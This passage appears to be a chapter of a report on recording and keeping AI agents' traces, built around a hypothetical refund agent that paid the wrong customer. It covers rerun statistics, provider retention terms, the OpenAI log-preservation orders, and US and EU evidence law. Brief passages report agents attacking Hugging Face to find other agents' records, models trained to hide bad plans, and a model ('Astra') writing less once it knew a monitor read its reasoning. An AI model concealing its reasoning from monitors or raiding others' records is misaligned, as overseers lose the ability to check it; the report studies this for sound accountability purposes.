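Small parts of the context can greatly change a model's output. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, giving them the same search results each time. The models were 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite a publisher among their first three sources when the system's memory included a note that the user preferred it. An investigator who saved the question and the search results but not the note could not explain the difference.

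In the Keller case, the retailer could save the prompts and tool results, but the provider has the weights, seeds and software that runs the model. Neither company could repeat the run alone, so a contract between them would have to specify what each keeps.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "Maria" a probability of 98% and "Martin" 2%, the software will pick "Martin" in about one run in fifty from the same context. Saving the random seed lets investigators repeat the draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token.

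Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently when it is rerun. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 0.4, the result is 0.4. Providers process many customers' requests in batches to save time, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

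Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open model the same request, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave New York City. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

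With ordinary software, an exact rerun of the Keller payment could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the model at the same moment, which the retailer cannot know. A provider could offer the slower, repeatable calculation for agents that move money, but few customers would want to pay for it on every request.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that when a failure does not recur, developers may be unable to tell whether a defect, chance or the environment caused it. They add that current testing tools give little help with logging or controlling the random parts of a run.

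### Models that change or disappear

Providers also replace models without changing the name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The March version was 84% accurate at identifying whether a number was prime, and the June version was 51% accurate. They could make the comparison only because OpenAI still offered both versions under separate, dated names. A log should therefore include the model's dated name. Hagar's software records both the name the researcher requested and the one returned.

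A dated model name does not identify the software that runs the model. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company had not meant to change the models. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Someone who took a prompt that got a bad answer in that hour and reran it on the same weights after the repair might well find nothing wrong. The log would also need to include the server and software version that handled the request.

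Most providers eventually stop offering a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that around a hundred academic papers had relied on. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept access open for them.

Storage space is a poor reason to delete an old model. A model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping it available to customers is expensive because that occupies specialised chips. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later reruns much more feasible, but the commitment gives investigators no right to use the weights, and the weights do not include the original software.

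Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, so an investigator does not need the developer's permission. The company that deployed the model still has to record which copy it ran and how.

### What 300 clean reruns prove

Suppose the retailer and the provider manage to recreate the conditions of the Keller payment. They run the agent 300 times with the original context, and it picks Maria every time. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The retailer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

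After n clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. The hundred reruns in the Keller case would therefore leave room for a failure rate of 3%. To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 such cases, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean runs. If the retailer handles 2,000 refunds a year in which two customers share a surname, a failure rate of 1% would mean about 20 wrong payments a year.

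The calculation is also valid only if the reruns happen under conditions similar to the original ones. If the error occurs mostly when the provider's servers are busy, 300 reruns on a quiet night would make the agent look safer than it is.

Reruns are most informative when investigators change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent picks Martin in 6 of 300 runs with the original system prompt, and in none of 300 runs after the retailer deletes an instruction to finish refunds quickly. If the instruction made no difference, the chance that all six errors would fall in the original group is about 1 in 64. This is fairly good evidence that the instruction contributes to the error, and a log of a single run could not have provided it.

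But a rerun shows what the agent tends to do, and the retailer also has to establish what happened on one particular day. The October report on NovaFabric calls running the agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Suppose the log omits the text that the database returned. Investigators find that the agent picks Martin in 2% of runs when the two customer records are separate, and in every run when the database has merged them. If a merged record and two separate ones seemed equally likely beforehand, the payment to Martin makes a merged record about 98% likely, since 1/(1 + 0.02) is about 0.98. If the database merges records in only one lookup in a thousand, the same rerun results make a merged record about 5% likely, and the model is probably at fault. The saved text of the original search, probably a few kilobytes, would have shown whether the records were merged.

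## Arguments for keeping less, and the replies

The saved text of that search would also contain the address of Martin Keller, who appeared in the results only because he shared a surname with another customer. Most records that help an investigator also hold private information. The company that keeps them has to protect them, pay to store them and perhaps hand them to an opponent in court. These are reasons to delete records after a short time.

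### What the providers keep

The company that runs an agent and the provider of its model can each keep a copy of the agent's trace. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) advises companies to build their own record, because the provider's copy expires on a schedule the provider sets. The table gives the main retention terms from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*. An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model.

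| Service | What the provider keeps by default |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days more |
| OpenAI API | Inputs and outputs for 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days |
| Either API with zero data retention | No inputs or outputs |
| Anthropic's most capable models | Inputs and outputs for 30 days |
| Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers | Transcripts until the customer deletes them |

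Under a zero data retention contract, an AI provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs by default. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its automatic safety checks, and may keep text to comply with the law or combat misuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

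Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who have zero data retention for its other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) applies the same requirement to customers who use these models through Google Cloud or Amazon, but their data stays with the cloud company.

Agents that run on a user's own computer have separate retention rules. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives an organisation access to records of how its staff use Claude, stores transcripts of local sessions with the programming agent Claude Code for six years by default. It does not capture sessions under zero data retention.

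Maria Keller complained after three weeks. Under a 30-day default, the retailer would have had about nine days left to ask the provider for its copy. Under zero data retention, the retailer would have had only its own log. If the provider had shown the retailer only summaries of the model's reasoning, the original reasoning would probably be permanently lost.

### Privacy

OpenAI (2025) told the court in its dispute with the New York Times that people use ChatGPT to learn about a relative's illness, plan a household budget or write wedding vows. Businesses send it trade secrets and confidential legal material. An agent may collect even more, because it reads emails and files, many of them written by people who never chose to use it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists an agent's browser history among the records that are useful to investigators but sensitive. Deleting a record protects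 people whatever the company, its future owners or the courts later decide, whereas a promise about who may read it depends on all three.

The law partly supports keeping less. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose for using the data requires, and people can often demand that it erase their data.

But finding out why an agent harmed someone can also be a legitimate purpose, and the right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. The person described in a record may also be the victim. Maria would hardly benefit if the retailer deleted her data to protect her privacy and then could not explain where her money had gone. This justifies keeping refund records for as long as customers take to complain. Keeping everyone's deleted conversations in case some of them matter is much harder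 to justify. A court ordered OpenAI to do roughly that in 2025.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to train its models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could measure how often it reproduced their articles for users. OpenAI still had tens of billions of conversations, but it was permanently deleting any that users had erased or had held in "Temporary Chat" mode.

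Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recounts in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that in January 2025 she refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the deleted chats. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and never said it would preserve the chats without an order. On 13 May she directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

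The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and the API. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Wang soon clarified that it also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to hundreds of millions of people and would take months of engineering. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to read articles without paying were more likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no proof and that it had already offered them a sample of the conversations it still held. Two users tried to intervene, but Wang turned both down. One of them, Aidan Hunt, had alleged that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program", according to Slashdot. Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025)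 reported that Wang told OpenAI the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public.

The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

If deleted chats differ from the rest, a sample of the surviving chats can mislead. Suppose users delete a third of all chats, and article text appears in 3% of the deleted chats but only 1% of the others. The true rate is about 1.7%, but even a large sample of the surviving chats will give a rate of about 1%. OpenAI was right that nobody had demonstrated such a difference, but that was hard to do while it was deleting the chats. A random sample of 10,000 deleted chats would have measured the 3% to within about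 a third of a percentage point, and would have been far less intrusive than keeping them all. The court ordered a sampling exercise, but the public version of a later filing by the publishers, News Plaintiffs (2026), redacts the results.

But a small random sample would not help with a case like Maria's. If the retailer kept one trace in a thousand, it would almost certainly have deleted hers.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team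 could open the stored chats, and that it would not hand them to anyone "at this time".

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also asked for a sample of the logs that OpenAI kept in its ordinary business. They wanted 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to run a search and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. This would have exposed fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search.

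Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and Stein upheld this on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards the judges relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the evidence. Stein also noted that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. The same would not be true of everyone whose emails an agent reads.

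OpenAI delivered the sample in December with 19 billion redactions. Wang called it unusable, and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer.

In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error, and that the finished sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web. Much of the testimony they cite is blacked out. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history". On 2 November the wider case was still awaiting a ruling on whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20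 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

The deleted chats that caused the original outcry therefore stayed locked away, while the publishers argued over conversations that OpenAI would mostly have kept anyway. Users still lost something, because OpenAI had to keep chats it had promised to erase.

### Security

A store of traces attracts thieves because it holds in one place what they would otherwise have to gather from many systems. A refund agent's traces might include addresses, bank details and passwords. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for records of other agents' attempts. Keeping traces longer also increases the damage from a theft, since a year of traces contains about twelve times as much data as a month of them.

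But investigators also need records of a break-in, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may not discover the theft until the logs are gone. Stored text can also reveal attacks in progress, which is the reason Anthropic gives for requiring retention with its most capable models. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and the pattern is visible only when the requests are analysed together.

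Several precautions reduce the danger without shortening retention. Under Anthropic's policy, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags possible harm, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Darinor recommends giving the agent permission to add to its log but not to read it. An attacker who hijacks the agent then cannot use that permission to steal old traces. A company can also remove passwords before storing anything, because investigators rarely need them.

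### Cost

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times a day, and each run produces a trace of 5 million tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, one trace takes up 20 megabytes and a day's traces 20 gigabytes. Amazon's list price for standard cloud storage has long been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month.

For comparison, suppose the company also records the agent's screen on video. If each run lasts an hour and is recorded at 2 megabits per second, one recording takes up 900 megabytes, and a day's recordings take up 900 gigabytes. The table shows the monthly bill at the same price once the store has filled up.

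| Retention period | Text stored | Monthly cost | Video stored | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6 TB | $14 | 27 TB | $621 |
| 1 year | 7.3 TB | $168 | 329 TB | $7,556 |
| 6 years | 43.8 TB | $1,007 | 1,971 TB | $45,333 |

Storing one text trace for a year costs about half a cent. If the model costs 1 dollar per million tokens, the run that produced the trace costs 5 dollars, or roughly 900 times as much. Storage would still be a small expense at ten times the price. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete text within a month, though it is a reasonable one to delete video. Instead of recording video, the company could save one image per action, which at 200 kilobytes per image would take 60 megabytes for a run of 300 actions.

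Keeping records costs more than the storage, because people have to search them, remove private details and argue about them. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence in the publishers' case. Some of that work was less expensive than the total suggests. In a declaration quoted by News Plaintiffs, an OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of full time, or three to four working days in all. That excludes the computing cost, which is redacted in the public filing.

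### Legal exposure

A company that keeps detailed records gives its opponents more to search. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An opponent can usually find a sentence in so many records that looks bad out of context, even if the company did nothing wrong. A competitor that kept no records would have none to produce, so careful record-keepers may feel that the law punishes them. Axon gave a similar reason for deleting draft police reports.

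The argument that records expose a company to liability explains why the company might prefer to delete them, but it gives nobody else a reason to want them deleted. These records create liability because they may help someone with a claim against the company.

Records can also help the company that keeps them. Stein accepted that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could support OpenAI's defence. The publishers say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its own API logs for the examples of copied text in the complaint. Deleting records is also legally risky, because the publishers now want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, systematic copying.

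### Candour

People write differently when they expect a stranger to read what they wrote. If the journal order leads executives to stop keeping journals, a future court will have less evidence. OpenAI argues that people use ChatGPT more freely when they control which conversations it keeps, and pilots' unions made a similar argument about cockpit recordings.

Baker and colleagues found that training can teach a model to hide bad plans, even though it has no reputation to protect. If a developer trains a new model on stored traces after removing passages in which the agent admitted to guessing, the new model may write fewer such admissions, even if it guesses just as often.

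A short retention period would do little about this, because a developer can train on a trace the day an agent writes it. Astra wrote less when it learned that a monitor would read its reasoning, and deleting the text a month later would not have changed that. A rule against training on stored traces addresses the problem more directly. Anthropic promises never to train on retained API data without the customer's express permission, though mainly to protect customers.

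A short retention period protects people better than limits on who may read their chats, since a court may lift those limits. A chat that a provider erases after a month cannot surface in a divorce case three years later.

### Compromises, and what each loses

How well any compromise works depends on how long people take to discover a harm. Suppose people discover half of a retailer's wrong refunds within three weeks, half of the remainder in the next three weeks, and so on. If the retailer deletes logs after 30 days, 37% of the wrong refunds will be discovered too late to check the logs. If it keeps them for 90 days, the figure falls to 5%. Some harms take far longer to discover. If a lending agent treats one group of applicants slightly worse than another, the difference may become visible only after years of decisions.

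A company can base how long it keeps records on risk, as Anthropic does when it requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic chose that tier to catch serious misuse such as espionage and extortion, so it does not cover every kind of harm. A cheap model with access to a bank account can send 9,000 dollars to the wrong person. A retailer that uses an AI agent would do better to base the retention period on what the agent can do.

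The retailer could also keep only part of each trace and delete the rest after 90 days. The text of the database search, the approval, the model's version and the reasoning just before the payment might take up 50 kilobytes. At 1,000 runs a day, six years of these records would take up about 110 gigabytes and cost about $2.50 a month to store. But the retailer would lose anything its engineers had failed to recognise as important. Darinor suggests keeping a hash of every context and the full text of only those parts that are hard to reconstruct, but nobody can recover the rest from a hash.

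An automatic hold suspends deletion when something goes wrong. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise building controls that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. The retailer could trigger a hold whenever a customer complains or the bank reverses a payment. This keeps very little data about people who were not involved, but if the complaint arrives on day 31 of a 30-day retention period, the data has already been deleted. The hold also has to reach the model's provider, which will otherwise delete its own copy on schedule.

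Sealed storage keeps the whole record but restricts who can open it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer either stores the text or controls the keys to an encrypted copy at OpenAI. Automated software looks for misuse across related requests and reports only the kind of activity it found to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has a similar arrangement that puts what it calls "Sealed Safety Data" in the customer's storage.

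Both designs protect the customer from the provider, but neither was built to protect a victim from the customer. If the retailer controls the only key, it can destroy that key and make the Keller trace permanently unreadable. An independent trustee could hold an encrypted copy and a spare key, and release them only when a court or both sides asked. The retailer would have to pay the trustee, whose archive would be another target for thieves. Maria would also need to know that the encrypted copy existed, and the trustee would still have to delete it eventually.

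Redaction can destroy the fact that matters. According to Wang, OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations had over a thousand redactions per log. In the Keller trace, replacing every name with a black bar would hide that two customers shared a surname. A consistent code for each name would preserve that fact, because Maria and Martin would have different first-name codes but the same surname code. But other details might still identify the customers, and the retailer cannot undo a bad redaction once it has deleted the original.

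Limits on use restrict what people may do with a record but leave it intact, so they lose no evidence even when a harm takes years to discover. In the OpenAI case, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that the publishers may search the 20 million conversations but may not copy or print anything that is not directly relevant. Someone has to enforce such limits, and a company's own policy may not be enough. OpenAI called its data commitments to API customers "ironclad", but those commitments allowed the company to keep data for longer when the law required it, and in May 2025 the court required it to do so.

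## Legal duties to record, and who bears the cost of a missing record

The court could order OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations because the conversations existed. American courts can punish a company for destroying records, but American law seldom requires the company to create them in the first place. The European Union has passed rules that do require this for some AI systems, but most of them do not apply yet.

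### Rule 37(e) and data that never existed

Spoliation is the legal term for losing or destroying evidence that one had a duty to preserve. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic data. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court has to find three things before it can impose sanctions:

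- The party should have preserved the data because it anticipated litigation.
- It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
- Nobody can restore or replace the data through further discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other.

The court's options then depend on harm and intent. If the loss damages the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court may presume that the data was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the data. Allman (2020) quotes the view that this intent requirement was the biggest change the 2015 amendments made for electronic data. Some courts had previously allowed the presumption for negligence, but negligence like Tesla's in the Benavides case would no longer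 be enough.

The drafters were lenient because companies that feared severe sanctions were spending too much effort and money on preserving data, according to the official note reproduced by the e-Discovery Team.

In the Keller case, the retailer should expect a dispute once Maria complains, three weeks after the payment. If its log deletes entries after 14 days, the evidence is gone before any duty to preserve it arises. If the retailer keeps logs for 30 days and lets deletion continue after her complaint, a court may hold it responsible for the loss. But if the log never had a field for approvals, nothing has been lost and Rule 37(e) does not apply, even if the retailer left the field out to avoid lawsuits. A federal judge cannot easily avoid this result, because the drafters' note rules out using the court's inherent authority or state law to decide when the rule's measures apply. Some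 states let a victim sue separately over spoliation, and the rule does not affect those claims.

It can be hard to distinguish losing data from never creating it. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films, and sought records of what its users had requested. TorrentSpy had left its server's logging function off, so the requests stayed in working memory only briefly. A federal magistrate judge in California held that data in working memory counted as stored information and ordered TorrentSpy to start saving it. She did not punish the company for what it had already lost. By her reasoning, a company that expects a dispute may have to save an agent's context, even if its software normally discards the context after each step. This would not help Maria, because the context disappeared three weeks before she complained.

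A separate legal duty to keep records makes sanctions more likely. The Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* describes two ways a breach can count against a company. If the company knew of the duty and normally obeyed it, a court may infer that this loss was intentional. If the duty exists to protect people like the victim, a court may conclude that the company should have foreseen a lawsuit. But these arguments also apply only to lost data.

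### Whether a missing log can be a defect

A victim could argue instead that the product was defective because it kept no log. In many American states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the defect caused her harm. The alternative design is easy to show, since adding a field to a log costs very little, but causation is much harder. An approval field in the retailer's log would have helped Maria show what went wrong, but it would probably not have stopped the payment to Martin.

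The argument could succeed in a case like the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas. A keystroke log would not have protected the first patient, but it might have led the manufacturer's engineers to the error before the second overdose. The second patient's family could argue that the missing log helped cause the patient's death.

This reasoning works when a company would probably have read the log and acted on it before the next accident. It might apply where gaps in data prevent the manufacturer from noticing a pattern of crashes, as NHTSA reported in its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It does not work for a first accident, or for a company that stores logs and never looks at them.

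Plaintiffs have started to treat AI models as products. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of a design defect under strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. If courts accept that approach, a claim based on missing logs would at least have a legal basis, though the victim would still have to prove causation.

American courts have gone further when a statute required the record. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages from an employer that had not kept proper records of their hours, as federal law required. The Supreme Court held that the workers only had to prove that they had done unpaid work and give enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer then had to produce precise records or show that the estimate was unreasonable.

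Florida's Supreme Court applied a similar idea to medicine in *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987). A patient suffered a ruptured ectopic pregnancy after a sterilisation operation, and the hospital could not produce the surgeon's report. The court held that if missing or inadequate records prevent a patient from making her case, the hospital may have to prove it was not negligent.

Both cases change who has to prove what when a record is missing, without treating the missing record as a defect. This helps the victim of a first accident as much as the victim of a second. Both also apply to records that nobody ever made, which Rule 37(e) does not cover.

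### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product regulated under Annex I, such as a medical device. The retailer's refund agent fits neither category, so the duty would not apply to it.

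Article 12 requires the log to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit-scoring agent, Article 12 does not specify whether the log must include the text the agent retrieved, its reasoning or an employee's approval. Nian and colleagues showed that what the log includes determines which rules anyone can later check.

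The system's provider (Article 19) and the organisation using it (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been enough for Maria, but far too short for a lending agent whose bias becomes visible only after years of decisions. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. An investigator in year three could therefore read how the provider designed the system but find no record of how it behaved.

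None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also limits which systems they will cover:

- A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. New units of the same model are exempt too. A company that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without the required log, provided it leaves the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
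- Cars remain outside Article 12 and follow their own approval rules, such as those on the DSSAD.
- Machinery has also moved out. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The articles it has to reflect include the provider's duty to keep logs but not the user's.
- For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the logging duties where the law for that sector already gives equivalent protection.

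The exemption for existing systems could leave weaknesses in logging unfixed, because a provider that wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to keep an old design unchanged.

Companies normally show that they comply with EU product rules by following a harmonised standard, which in this case would specify what a log should contain. The international standard meant to cover AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. The European Union gives delays in standards generally as a main reason for the postponement, and asks the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. Until engineers have an agreed list of fields to log, two companies could both claim to obey Article 12 while keeping very different evidence.

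### Telling the authorities before changing the system

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must also investigate, and during the investigation it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

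This rule addresses silent updates by giving the authorities a chance to ask for a copy of the old version first. But it only requires the provider to inform them, so a provider that sends an email and installs the update an hour later may have complied. A requirement to preserve the old version before changing anything would protect the evidence better and still let the provider fix a dangerous fault quickly.

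Article 73 kept its original application date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that obligations the 2026 amendments do not address keep their original dates. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define those systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, already in force, to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. When OpenAI replaced the system that held its agents' first message board, it destroyed evidence about a research model it had never released. Article 73 would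 probably not have applied, even if it had been fully in force.

### Presumptions of defect under EU law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

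Suppose software that controls an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. Under Article 9, the patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, so the manufacturer might have to explain its log instead of just handing over long lists of numeric codes.

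Article 10 puts pressure on a manufacturer that refuses. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage he suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

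If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about disclosure does not cover a log that never existed, because the manufacturer cannot disclose what it does not have. But under the presumption about safety requirements, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks the means to log information about its operation when EU or national law requires it to, according to Recital 46 of the directive's preamble.

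That condition leaves gaps for several years. An insulin pump that goes on sale in 2027 will fall under the Product Liability Directive, but the AI Act's logging duty for medical devices starts in August 2028. Unless another law requires a log, a patient injured by the pump cannot use this presumption. The time limits also differ. The patient has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the AI Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months. A company could therefore lawfully delete the log in month seven, before receiving the patient's claim in month thirty.

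Article 10 also helps some claimants who have no log. When proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, the court must presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. A missing log should help him show that proof is difficult, but it does not make a defect more likely. He might rerun the system to show that a defect is likely. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling on heart devices made by Boston Scientific, in which the EU's highest court allowed a device to count as defective because its product group failed much more often than normal, without proof of a fault in that particular device. An expert who showed that one version of the pump's software gave overdoses unusually often could make a similar argument without a record of the patient's own case.

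The table compares what the two systems do when an important record is missing from a claim over an injury.

| What happened to the record | US Rule 37(e) | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The product never made it | No sanction | Defect presumed if a safety law required the log; otherwise the claimant must show difficulty and a likely defect |
| The company deleted it before it could expect a claim | Usually no sanction | Usually no presumption from the deletion itself |
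| The company carelessly deleted it later | Measures to repair the harm to the claimant's case | Mostly a matter for national courts |
| The company deleted it to defeat the claim | Court may presume the worst or decide the case | Mostly a matter for national courts |
| The company has it but refuses to disclose it | Other rules apply: an order to produce it, then sanctions | Defect presumed |

Maria Keller could not use the directive, because it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not 9,000 dollars sent to the wrong account. She would have to rely on her contract with the retailer. Many mistakes that agents make with money will fall outside the directive for the same reason.

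### What California and New York require developers to keep

American states have mostly regulated what developers of the largest models must publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under its main record-keeping rule, a developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 does not require anyone to log an agent's actions, approvals or reasoning.

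New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have required large developers to keep their safety protocols, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law before it took effect in 2027. The rule on test records may not have survived in its original form.

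These laws mainly preserve records about a system, which might help an investigator learn whether a developer had tested its model for a particular danger. A much narrower California law, SB 524, preserves a record of what an agent did on a particular day by requiring police to keep the first drafts that AI writes for their reports.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

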